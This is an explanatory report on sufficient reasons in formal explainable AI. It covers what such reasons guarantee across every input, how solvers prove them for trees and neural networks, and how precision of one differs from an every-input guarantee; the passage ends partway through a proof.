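# Does a sufficient reason for a prediction guarantee what the model does on every input?

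## What is a sufficient reason, and what would it guarantee?

In explainable artificial intelligence, the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do, a sufficient reason is a part of an input that is enough by itself to fix the model's output. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application that lists forty facts about the applicant. If three of those facts ensure a rejection whatever the other thirty-seven are, the three are a sufficient reason for it. The idea belongs to formal explainable AI, a branch of the field whose practitioners want explanations that come with a mathematical proof. Most of the better-known methods instead estimate how much each feature mattered.

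What a sufficient reason guarantees depends on how literally one takes "whatever the other thirty-seven happen to be". Researchers use similar wording for claims of quite different strength, so the definitions need care.

### The definition

A classifier is a function f that gives each input one label. An input is a list of values, one per feature. A feature might be an applicant's income or the answer to a yes-or-no question. The input space is every combination of values that the features can take. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use these definitions in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, and their classifier has a label for every combination. That includes combinations that never occur, such as a three-year-old loan applicant with forty years of work experience.

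Take an input x and a subset S of its features. A matching input is any input z that has the same values as x on the features in S, written z_S = x_S. Then S is a sufficient reason for the label f(x) if

for all z in the input space with z_S = x_S, f(z) = f(x).

There is no probability in this definition. One matching input with a different label, a counterexample, disqualifies S, however strange that input may be.

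The full set of features is always sufficient, because the only input that matches x on every feature is x itself, so the interesting reasons are small ones. A reason is minimal if dropping any feature from it allows a counterexample. One decision can have minimal reasons of different sizes, so a minimal reason is not necessarily the smallest. Below, a sufficient reason need not be minimal unless the text says so.

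### Where the idea and its names come from

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced the notion for classifiers that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that gives the same label as the classifier on every input, and used it to compute explanations. They called the minimal ones PI-explanations, after the "prime implicants" of Boolean logic. One of their classifiers predicted the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican they found 30 PI-explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. With the nine votes in either one fixed, he could have reversed any or all of the other seven and the classifier would still have labelled him a Republican.

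Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same concept through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to facts that would entail it. They wrote the model as a set of logical constraints and looked for a minimal part of the input that, together with those constraints, entails the prediction. An automated solver checks the entailment. Their approach works for any model that can be written in a form the solver handles, and they applied it to neural networks. The name "abductive explanation" comes from this line of work. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, gave the PI-explanation the name "sufficient reason".

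Usage has not settled since. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, treat the three names as interchangeable and require minimality under all of them. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, say "abductive explanation" when they require minimality and "weak abductive explanation" when they don't, and they note that other authors use "sufficient reason" for both. "Minimal sufficient reason" is also used, and theoretical computer scientists say "certificate". *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes prime implicants and sufficient reasons as closely related but not identical. According to Darwiche and Hirth, a prime implicant belongs to the classifier as a whole, while a sufficient reason must consist of values that the explained input has.

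### Susan and Greg apply to college

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the definition with a small admission classifier. It has four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is a first-time applicant (F), has a high grade point average (G) and has work experience (W). The output is "admit" exactly when

E and (not F or G or W)

is true. An applicant must pass the exam and must also have applied before, have good grades or have worked.

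Susan passed the exam, is a first-time applicant, has a high grade point average and has never worked. The classifier admits her, and the only minimal reason is {E, G}. Fixing E and G at "yes" and letting F and W vary gives four matching inputs, and the formula is true for all four. Fixing E alone is not enough, because a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither good grades nor work experience is rejected. Fixing G alone is not enough either, because anyone who failed the exam is rejected.

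Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has a low grade point average and has work experience. He is also admitted, and two minimal reasons each suffice for this. One is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Darwiche and Hirth therefore use the word "because" only for cases like Susan's, which have a single minimal reason.

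These are toy features, but researchers have translated Bayesian network classifiers, random forests and some neural networks into Boolean formulas of this kind, as Darwiche and Marquis (2021) note in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a common complaint that sufficient reasons are too rigid. Because a sufficient reason must hold over the entire input space, it can need so many features that it no longer explains much. For example, the voting classifier has 506 PI-explanations across all its decisions, each with at least nine votes. Explanations become too large for people at roughly that size, according to a 1956 paper by Miller cited in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025).

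The usual remedy is to tolerate some counterexamples as long as they are improbable. For this one needs a distribution D, which says how likely each input is. There are then three things one might assert about a set of features S:

- Every matching input keeps the label: f(z) = f(x) for all z with z_S = x_S.
- Matching inputs keep the label with probability one: Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) = 1, with z drawn from D.
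- Matching inputs keep the label with probability at least δ: Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ, with z drawn from D and δ a number such as 0.95.

S is a sufficient reason exactly when the every-input claim holds. A set that satisfies the claim with δ is a δ-sufficient reason. If every matching input keeps the label, then the probability of keeping it is one under any distribution that can produce matching inputs, and therefore at least δ. The reverse implications do not hold in general. The two probability claims also require a specified distribution D, but the every-input claim does not.

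Papers often treat the every-input claim and the probability-one claim as the same. Bassan and colleagues and Subercaseaux and colleagues both write that setting δ to 1 recovers the original definition. This is correct for Subercaseaux and colleagues, because their features are binary and their distribution is uniform over the matching inputs, so each of those inputs has a positive probability. But Bassan and colleagues allow any distribution D, which makes the statement too strong, because the probability can be one even when counterexamples exist, as long as D gives them probability zero.

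*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines two more quantities for anchors, which are if-then rules found by sampling. The precision of a rule is the probability that an input drawn from D keeps the label, given that the rule applies to it. The coverage is the probability that the rule applies to an input drawn from D. Both definitions also apply to sets of fixed values. The precision of S is the left-hand side of the δ claim, and the coverage of S is the probability that an input drawn from D matches S.

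If a fair coin decides each of the four admission features, Susan's reason {E, G} has precision 1 and coverage 1/4. The single feature {E} has coverage 1/2 and precision 7/8, because one of its eight matching inputs leads to a rejection. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an anchor "perfect" when its precision is 1. This means that matching inputs get the same prediction with probability 1, which doesn't guarantee that every matching input does.

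### One counterexample in a million

One eighth is a large gap, and the example used in the rest of this report has a much smaller one. It has 21 binary features, named a and t1 to t20. The output is 1 when a = 1 and at least one t is 0, and it is 0 otherwise. The input to explain has a = 1 and every t equal to 0, so its output is 1.

The set {a} is not a sufficient reason. Fixing a = 1 leaves twenty features free, so 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs match. The output is 1 on all of them except the one in which every t is 1.

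Adding t1, which is 0 in the explained input, gives the set {a, t1}, which is a sufficient reason. With t1 fixed at 0, the t's can't all be 1, so the output is 1 on all 524,288 matching inputs. The set is also minimal, because dropping t1 allows the one counterexample again, and dropping a allows inputs with a = 0, where the output is 0. Any other t would also work in place of t1, so this prediction has twenty minimal reasons, each consisting of a and one of the t's.

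With a fair coin for each feature, the figures are these:

| Fixed features | Matching inputs | Counterexamples | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1,048,576 | 1 | about 0.999999 | 1/2 |
| {a, t1} | 524,288 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

For many purposes {a} is the better explanation, because it is shorter and applies to twice as many inputs, though it is wrong about one of them. That input, with a = 1 and every t equal to 1, makes the claim "whenever a = 1, the output is 1" false. If D never produced that input, the precision of {a} would rise to exactly 1, but the claim would still be false.

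Excluding the last counterexamples can require fixing far more than one extra feature. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the output is 1 when the weighted sum reaches 1,250. The explained input has every feature at 1. Fixing only the first feature gives a precision of at least 0.999999 when the others are set by coin flips, because about half of those 999 features will then be 1 and only 250 need to be. A sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 more. Those 250 features exclude more than 10^200 counterexamples, which are a tiny share of the inputs that match on the first feature.

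### What lies outside the guarantee

Even a true sufficient reason covers only matching inputs. Susan's reason, {E, G}, is the exam and her good grades, but this doesn't mean that good grades are required. Greg was admitted with poor grades. He doesn't match {E, G}, so Susan's reason doesn't apply to him.

A sufficient reason covers fewer inputs than it first appears to, because it is restricted to exact values. Ji and Darwiche give the example of a patient whom a classifier labels as susceptible to a disease, with the sufficient reason that she is 55 or older and has blood type A. The classifier would give the same label to a patient of the same age with blood type B, but the reason doesn't cover that patient. A reason's validity therefore doesn't establish how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

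The guarantee concerns the function f, not whether its predictions are correct. A classifier that mislabels an X-ray has sufficient reasons for the wrong label, and they are just as valid as those for a correct one.

### Why anyone would want it

Shih and colleagues had in mind decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, rejecting an application or recommending surgery. They argue that explanations of such decisions are central to assigning blame and responsibility. A claim about every input has a practical advantage here because a single case can refute it. Suppose the college tells a rejected applicant that failing the exam was enough by itself to get her rejected. If she finds one person who failed the exam and whom the same classifier admitted, the college's statement is false. If the college had said only that 95% of applicants who fail are rejected, that one case would not refute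 it.

Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that a bank's customer would hardly care whether her explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%, and that seems right. Going from 95% to every similar applicant is a difference in kind, because a single counterexample would then disprove the claim. It is less clear whether either kind of explanation would win her a dispute. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Freiesleben and colleagues that post-hoc explanations, those computed for an already trained model, are not enough to contest an algorithmic decision.

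Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or home town, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If even one sufficient reason contains no protected feature, the decision is unbiased, because any input that differs from the explained one only in protected features still matches that reason and so gets the same label.

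A δ-sufficient reason does not guarantee what the model does on every input, even when δ is very close to 1. Suppose the twenty t's in the running example were protected features. The decision would then be biased, because changing all twenty t's and nothing else flips the output from 1 to 0. The set {a} contains none of these features, and its precision of about 0.999999 looks like strong evidence of fairness. The input that reveals the bias is the only one that {a} gets wrong.

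Engineers can also use the guarantee in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2018, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva gave the certification of neural networks in safety-critical applications as a motive for their work. A survey of models that stand in for computationally intensive engineering simulations, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), recommends explanations based on logical entailment for aerospace and structural applications that require formal certification. A sufficient reason could supply one premise of a safety case, such as that a controller outputs "shut down" whenever two particular sensors show certain readings, whatever the other sensors show. The engineers would still have to argue separately that shutting down is the right response to those readings.

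## How can a reason be proved for every input?

Only four inputs match Susan's reason, few enough to check by hand. The bank's three facts leave 37 others open. If each of those is a yes-or-no fact, about 137 billion inputs match, and if even one has a continuous range, infinitely many do. A proof therefore has to cover all the matching inputs at once. The usual method is to use a program that searches for a counterexample and can also prove that none exists.

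### Searching for a counterexample

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, begin with a formula M that describes the model. Its variables stand for the features and the output, and it is true exactly when the output is the one that the model computes from those features. To M they add the explanation's fixed values and the statement that the label is different:

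(z_S = x_S) and M and (the label of z is not f(x)).

Any values that make the whole formula true describe a counterexample. A program called a solver searches for such values and returns either the values or the verdict "unsatisfiable", which means that none exist. That verdict proves that S is a sufficient reason.

In the 21-feature example, M makes the output 1 exactly when a = 1 and at least one t is 0. To test {a}, one adds a = 1 and "the output is 0". These statements force every t to be 1, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. To test {a, t1}, one also adds t1 = 0, which contradicts the requirement that every t be 1. The solver finds this contradiction in a few steps of deduction, without checking the 524,288 matching inputs.

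### Deleting features one at a time

The check tests a set that somebody has already proposed. To find a minimal reason, Ignatiev and his co-authors start from the whole input and delete:

1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Take the features in some order. For each one, check whether S without it is still sufficient.
3. If it is, drop the feature for good. If the solver finds a counterexample, keep the feature.

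One pass through the features is enough. Dropping more features can only add matching inputs, so a counterexample that blocked an earlier deletion would still block it at the end.

Suppose we try dropping a first in the running example, then t1 through t20 in order. Dropping a allows inputs with a = 0, whose output is 0, so a stays. Each of t1 to t19 can be dropped because at least one later t is still fixed at 0. That leaves t20 as the only t in S, and without it every t could be 1, so it stays. The result after 21 checks is {a, t20}. If the t's come in the opposite order, the result is {a, t1}. The last t checked is always the one kept, so which t appears in the explanation depends on the order of deletion, not on the model.

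### A proved reason for "reptile"

Real models need a longer formula. Ignatiev and his co-authors work through one for boosted trees, in which each of many small decision trees adds a number to one class's score and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Their example is a model trained on the Zoo dataset, which describes animals by 17 features. The model has one tree for each of seven classes, and each tree tests a single condition. It labels one of the animals, a pit viper, as a reptile.

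| Class | Condition | Score if true | Score if false | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | has a tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
| Bird | has feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | has six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | has fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | has a backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | gives milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
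| Reptile | is venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

Each row becomes a pair of implications, such as "if it has a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547" and "if it has no tail, the amphibian score is 0.0079". A deeper tree needs one implication for every path from root to leaf, and a class with several trees needs an equation that adds their contributions. The label "reptile" becomes six inequalities, one for each other class, requiring the reptile score to be higher than that class's score. Each threshold the trees use for a numerical feature, such as "age under 30", becomes a yes-or-no variable.

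The deletion algorithm then gives this reason for the pit viper: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The proof is short because the model is small. These six values fix the scores of all six rival classes, the highest of which is the mammal score, −0.0537. The reptile score then depends only on whether the animal is venomous, and it is at least −0.0445 either way. So the model predicts reptile for every input that matches the reason. But an anchor for the same snake also applies to a toad that the model labels an amphibian.

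The reason is also minimal, because dropping any one condition would let another class win. Without the condition on feathers, a feathered animal scores 0.2853 as a bird, and the conditions on milk, backbone, fins and legs each rule out another class in the same way. Without the condition on the tail, a non-venomous animal with no tail scores 0.0079 as an amphibian and −0.0445 as a reptile.

For a bear, which the model labels a mammal, giving milk is a sufficient reason because it gives the mammal class a score of 0.3615, higher than any other class can get. The proof covers every animal that gives milk, even one with feathers, fins and six legs. The proved reason for "reptile" works by ruling out the other six classes. It leaves out venom, even though that is the only feature the reptile tree uses.

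### How hard the check is

One counterexample disproves a false claim of sufficiency, and anyone can check it by running the model. A true claim generally has no equally short evidence. Such problems belong to the class coNP, in which "no" answers always have evidence that a computer can check quickly, whereas in the better-known class NP the "yes" answers do. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the searches a prover carries out for neural networks are generally NP-complete, which means as hard as any problem in NP. Proving that such a search has no solution is then coNP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases.

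Deletion needs one such check per feature, but it guarantees only a minimal reason. Finding a smallest reason is harder because it requires showing that there is some set of at most k features for which every matching input keeps the label. Problems with this "some, then every" form make up the class Σ2P, which most computer scientists believe is strictly harder than NP. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding a smallest reason is Σ2P-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, the common type that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. Their theorem covers matching inputs within a given distance of the explained one, and a large enough distance includes all of a bounded input space. They also prove that, with n features, it is still Σ2P-hard to guarantee a reason within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero.

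A smallest reason can take much longer to compute than a minimal one. In 2019 Ignatiev and colleagues explained boosted trees with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, replacing a faulty explanation with a minimal reason took 8 seconds on average, while computing a smallest one took 63. The minimal reasons had 9.0 features on average and the smallest had 6.3. On the other four datasets, computing a smallest reason took less than two seconds.

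For some kinds of model the check is easy:

- In a single decision tree, one goes through the leaves that have a different label. The reason holds if the fixed values contradict at least one condition on the way to each of them.
- In a linear model, one sets every free feature to the value that harms the label most and computes the score once. In the earlier model with 1,000 features, the worst case sets the 749 free features to 0, and the sum still just reaches the threshold.
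- In a monotonic model, raising a feature never lowers the output. One evaluation with all the free features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest settle the matter.

According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, exact procedures run in polynomial time for single decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles.

One can also do most of the computation in advance, as Shih and colleagues did when they converted each classifier into a decision diagram. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) similarly converts random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, into logical circuits, and then computes the reasons for individual decisions from those circuits. The conversion succeeded with at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets.

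### How large a model can be

Reasons can be proved for boosted trees of a practical size. In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues explained models with 50 trees per class and a depth of at most 3 or 4, trained on 21 public datasets. The largest formula had 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses. They ran the tests on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per explanation, and the reasons contained about nine features on average.

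Proving a reason is much harder for neural networks. The usual encoding gives each ReLU neuron a binary variable for whether it is on or off. Once these variables are all fixed, the rest of the network is linear, but the number of on-off patterns can double with every neuron. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) timed the standard method on the Australian dataset, which has 14 features. A batch of explanations took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, 150 seconds with three layers, and 6,156 seconds with four, about 41 times as long as with three.

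Several groups have tried to reduce the solver's work. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first try a quick calculation with intervals. Their example network has two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The hidden neurons compute max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x1 − x2), and the scores of the two classes are the sum and the difference of these values. For x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4. If x1 stays at 0.7 and x2 varies over its whole range, the first neuron stays between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. The first class therefore scores at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0. Since the first class always scores higher, x2 can be dropped from the reason without calling the solver.

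The intervals are wider than necessary because the calculation treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. If the intervals for the scores overlap, the solver is needed to determine whether the reason is sufficient. The intervals still simplify the solver's problem, because a neuron whose interval is entirely positive is always on and no longer needs a binary variable.

Gomes and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For a network with six layers of eight neurons, their method explained 20 images in 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes each, while the standard method took 9,171 seconds, or nearly eight minutes each. The extra calculation made their method slower on some smaller networks. The MNIST network has fewer than 7,000 weights and biases, but it is among the largest for which researchers have proved pixel-level reasons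 over the whole input space.

Queiroz and colleagues instead cut the range of a feature in half and simplify the network separately for each half, where more of the neurons are always on or always off. A set is sufficient exactly when it passes the check on both halves. Cutting three features this way reduced the 6,156 seconds to 3,867, and reduced the time on a heart-disease dataset from 3,318 seconds to 1,974. On a dataset about cars, the time rose from 387 seconds to 460 because the cuts removed no binary variables and only added work.

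Another approach, used in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), is to replace the network with a smaller one, built so that any reason proved for the smaller network is also valid for the original. Such a reason may contain unnecessary features, so the algorithm restores detail to the smaller network step by step until the reason is minimal for the original as well.

#### Fixing something other than pixels

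Soria and colleagues obtain proofs for realistically sized image classifiers by changing what the explanation fixes. They use prototype networks, in which a large standard image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors. The model compares these vectors with prototypes, which are vectors learned from parts of the training images. A linear layer then computes the class scores from the similarities.

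In their example, a network uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. For one picture, the similarities to the prototypes are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where the 8 is the similarity to a royal penguin's beak. The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network's built-in explanation is the beak alone, with the understanding that no other similarity exceeds 8. But another image could have the same beak similarity and higher similarities to the emperor prototypes. With similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, the network predicts emperor, by 137 to 115.

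Adding the second-highest similarity, 3, makes the explanation sufficient. No other prototype's similarity can then exceed 3, and even the worst combination gives emperor 81 and royal 95. Because the last layer is linear, this check takes only arithmetic. Soria and colleagues also use geometry to prove reasons. If a vector's distance to one prototype is known, the triangle inequality limits its distance to all the others.

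These proofs hold for every image because every image passes through the same last layers. But they don't show which pixels matter, and checking whether a new picture matches a reason requires running the image network on it. The reasons can also be very large. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the geometric method needed an average of 671 vector-prototype pairs for correctly classified pictures and all 98,000 available pairs for misclassified ones. A variant with tighter geometry exceeded the two-day time limit on some of the higher-resolution datasets.

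#### Models that are linear by design

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, explain the predictions of a model that classifies items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The model classifies a paper by the words in it and in the papers up to two links away. Its scores are linear in these words, so checking a reason takes only a quick worst-case calculation. The method handled a network of 19,717 papers, where a reason fixed 629 word occurrences on average.

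They prove something narrower than the every-input claim, though. The only free features are the words that are present, and the worst case is deleting some of them. The proof doesn't cover a paper with an additional word, even if that paper contains every word in the reason. The links between papers also stay fixed.

### What the proof takes for granted

The solver's verdict is about a formula. For it to hold for the model that people use, three further things must be true.

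The bounds on the features have to be right, because "every input" in a proof means every input within those bounds. Gomes and colleagues set a lowest and a highest value for each feature, for example 0.5 and 2.1 metres for a person's height. In their two-input network, x1 = 0.7 is a sufficient reason because x2 never exceeds 0.5. If x2 could go up to 0.8, then x2 = 0.75 would give both classes the same score, and the label would no longer be certain. Some authors set narrow bounds around the explained input, which makes the proof easier but the claim weaker.

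The software must also be correct. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present a library that explains tree-based models and uses the model itself to ensure that the explanations are faithful. In 2025 Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested it and reported many errors. The developers replied in PyXAI's *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They confirmed one bug, which they have fixed. The library broke ties incorrectly when two classes received equal votes from the trees in a random forest, and some of the resulting explanations were wrong. The developers think such cases were infrequent.

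They attribute most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. PyXAI explains the label of a 25-year-old with conditions such as "over 5 and not over 30", whereas the critics expected the exact value 25. That seems a fair answer to the complaints about minimality, but it doesn't excuse the bug, which produced false guarantees from a method whose main appeal is that its guarantees are true.

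A stronger safeguard is to have a computer check the explainer. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) proposes writing the algorithms in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, and then extracting a certified explainer. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reported that the first work on certified explanations had focused on monotonic classifiers, which need only two evaluations per check. Neural networks are harder, mostly because one would also have to certify the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers.

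Finally, the formula has to describe the model as it runs on a computer. Most encodings treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change a result, and on parallel hardware that order may vary from run to run.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this matters in practice. They took a trained network and a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers about robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the label unchanged, and found inputs that refuted the verifier's claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect features of the computing environment, such as the precision or the order of operations,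 and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested, including ones that handle their own rounding errors carefully, because the verifiers analyse the network as if it computed with real numbers. These experiments concern robustness, but a proof of sufficiency relies on the same kind of reasoning about the same idealised network.

How much rounding error matters depends on the margin. In the Zoo proof, the closest competing score stays 0.0092 below the predicted class's score, and each score is a single stored number, so rounding cannot change the prediction. A proof that shows only that one score is higher than another, with no minimum margin, does not rule out such a change. Soria and colleagues widen some of their bounds to allow for numerical error, which may make the explanations longer. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding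 error has a known limit, as a way to verify the network actually in use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness certificates.

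## When does probability one mean every input?

A solver can prove that every matching input keeps the label. Many explanation methods instead calculate a precision, the probability that a matching input keeps the label, and sometimes it is exactly 1. A precision of 1 can mean that every matching input keeps the label, but it can also occur when a whole region of matching inputs gets a different one. Whether such counterexamples can exist depends on the distribution and, when features are continuous, on whether the model's score can jump.

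### Where the two claims agree

A sufficient reason has precision 1 under every distribution over the matching inputs, since there is no counterexample to draw.

The converse also holds if "every distribution" is meant literally. Suppose S has precision 1 under every distribution but has a counterexample z. One of those distributions puts all its probability on z, which has the wrong label, so the precision of S under that distribution is 0. This contradicts the assumption, so S has no counterexample and is a sufficient reason.

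This proof would work with a much weaker assumption. A distribution concentrated on one point gives a precision of either 0 or 1, so any set with precision of at least 0.01 under every distribution is a sufficient reason. Tolerating a few counterexamples therefore only makes sense for a chosen distribution.

Nobody can check all distributions, but on a finite input space one is enough if it has full support, meaning that every input has a positive probability. If a counterexample z has probability p and the matching inputs have total probability q, then the precision of S is at most 1 − p/q, which is less than 1. So a precision of exactly 1 rules out every counterexample.

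### Relevant sets

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, work in this finite setting. Their features are binary, and a fair coin decides each feature that the explanation leaves free. They call S a δ-relevant set for f and x if

Pr(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

A δ-relevant set is a δ-sufficient reason under the uniform distribution. With d binary features, every input has probability 2^−d, so the distribution has full support and a 1-relevant set is exactly a sufficient reason. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) drops the restriction to binary features and two classes.

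*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) works through a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. The explained input has the values 4, 4 and 2. Fixing the first and third features leaves four matching inputs, all with the same label as the explained input. Fixing only the third leaves 16, of which 15 have that label. If all inputs are equally likely, the precision is 15/16, or 0.9375, which meets the threshold δ = 0.93. Under another distribution with full support, the precision could be 0.1 or 0.9999, depending on the probability of the one exception, but never 1. Fixing both the first and third features gives a precision of 1 under every such distribution.

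Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, call precision under the data distribution the "same-decision probability". They describe logical explanations as those that require this probability to be 1. For their discrete features, this description is correct if the data distribution gives every combination of feature values a positive probability. Otherwise, it can include explanations that don't guarantee the prediction on combinations with zero probability.

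Even where the definitions agree, checking δ = 1 differs from checking any smaller δ. A single counterexample refutes a precision of 1, which is why Wäldchen and colleagues place that check in coNP. Deciding whether the precision is at least 0.95 generally requires counting inputs, and they show that this check is hard for PP, the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities have some property.

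Deleting features one at a time also stops working, because adding a feature can lower a precision that is below 1. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate Boolean functions with one whose output is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1 or when x3 is 0. If the explained input has all three features at 1, the precisions under fair coins include these:

| Fixed features | Precision |
|---|---|
| {x1, x2, x3} | 1 |
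| {x2, x3} | 1/2 |
| {x1, x3} | 1/2 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 |
| {x1} | 3/4 |
| none | 5/8 |

With δ = 0.6, a pass that tries to delete x1, then x2, then x3 ends with {x1, x2}. The first two deletions fail because each would lower the precision to 1/2, and the third succeeds. But fixing x1 alone would have been enough, and so would fixing nothing. With δ = 1, the same pass also returns {x1, x2}, which is then the correct answer. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Arenas and co-authors that finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, although finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time.

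### Inputs that the data leave out

In the 21-feature example, the one counterexample to {a} has every t equal to 1. Suppose t1 and t2 record two answers to the same question and nobody can give both. No real record then has t1 = t2 = 1, so {a} has a precision of exactly 1 under the distribution of real records. If a data-entry error produces the all-ones input, the explanation will be wrong about it.

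Distributions taken directly from a dataset leave out far more inputs. Bassan and colleagues define an empirical distribution, in which the probability of an input is the share of the dataset's rows that equal it. A dataset with 10,000 rows gives a positive probability to at most 10,000 inputs, which in the running example is less than half a percent of the 2,097,152 possible inputs. Their remark that δ = 1 recovers the original definition is most clearly wrong for these distributions, and several of their own results concern them.

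An empirical precision of 1 may mean only that no other row matched. If no other row shares the explained applicant's income to the cent, fixing the income alone leaves just the applicant's own row. That row keeps its label, so the precision is 1 for any classifier.

Inputs outside the support of the data can fill whole regions of the input space. Suppose two sensors, u and v, measure the same temperature on a scale from 0 to 1. They agree in every record, so all the data lie on the diagonal u = v. A classifier outputs 1, for "overheating", when u exceeds 0.5 and |u − v| is below 0.1. The proposed explanation for its output on (0.8, 0.8) fixes only u.

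Under the data distribution, a matching input with u = 0.8 also has v = 0.8, so it keeps the label and the precision is 1. But if the second sensor fails and reads 0.1, the input is (0.8, 0.1) and the classifier outputs 0. With u at 0.8, the label is 1 only for v between 0.7 and 0.9, so counterexamples make up four fifths of the range of v. If we drew v uniformly, the same explanation would have a precision of 0.2.

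The model doesn't have to be badly behaved, either. This classifier can threshold the continuous score min(u − 0.5, 0.1 − |u − v|) at 0. The data contain no evidence about what the model does away from the diagonal.

### Exceptions with probability zero

On a continuous space, full support does not guarantee that probability one means every input. Suppose an explanation leaves one feature v free, the score is (v − 1/2)², and the label is 1 when the score is positive. Let v be uniform on [0, 1]. This distribution has full support, since every interval of positive length in [0, 1] has positive probability. The score is positive everywhere except at v = 1/2, where it is 0. A single point has probability zero, so the precision is 1 even though v = 1/2 is a counterexample.

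A random number generator that returns multiples of 2^−53 with equal probability would produce the exceptional value, exactly 0.5, about once in nine quadrillion draws. But if v is a share that someone types into a form, 0.5 is one of the more likely entries. The null set can be ignored in practice only if the inputs really come from something like the uniform distribution.

### A continuous score leaves only ties

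This failure is narrow. Let the score g be continuous, and let the label be 1 when g exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the explained input has label 1, and the distribution over the matching inputs has full support, so that every non-empty open set of matching inputs has a positive probability. If S has precision 1, then every matching input has a score of at least t. The proof goes like this:

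1. Suppose some matching input z has a score below t, short of it by an amount m.
2. Because g is continuous, all matching inputs close enough to z have scores within m of g(z), and these are also below t. The set of inputs on the wrong side of the threshold is therefore open.
3. Full support gives the neighbourhood of z a positive probability.
4. Every input in it has label 0, so the precision is less than 1, which contradicts the assumption.

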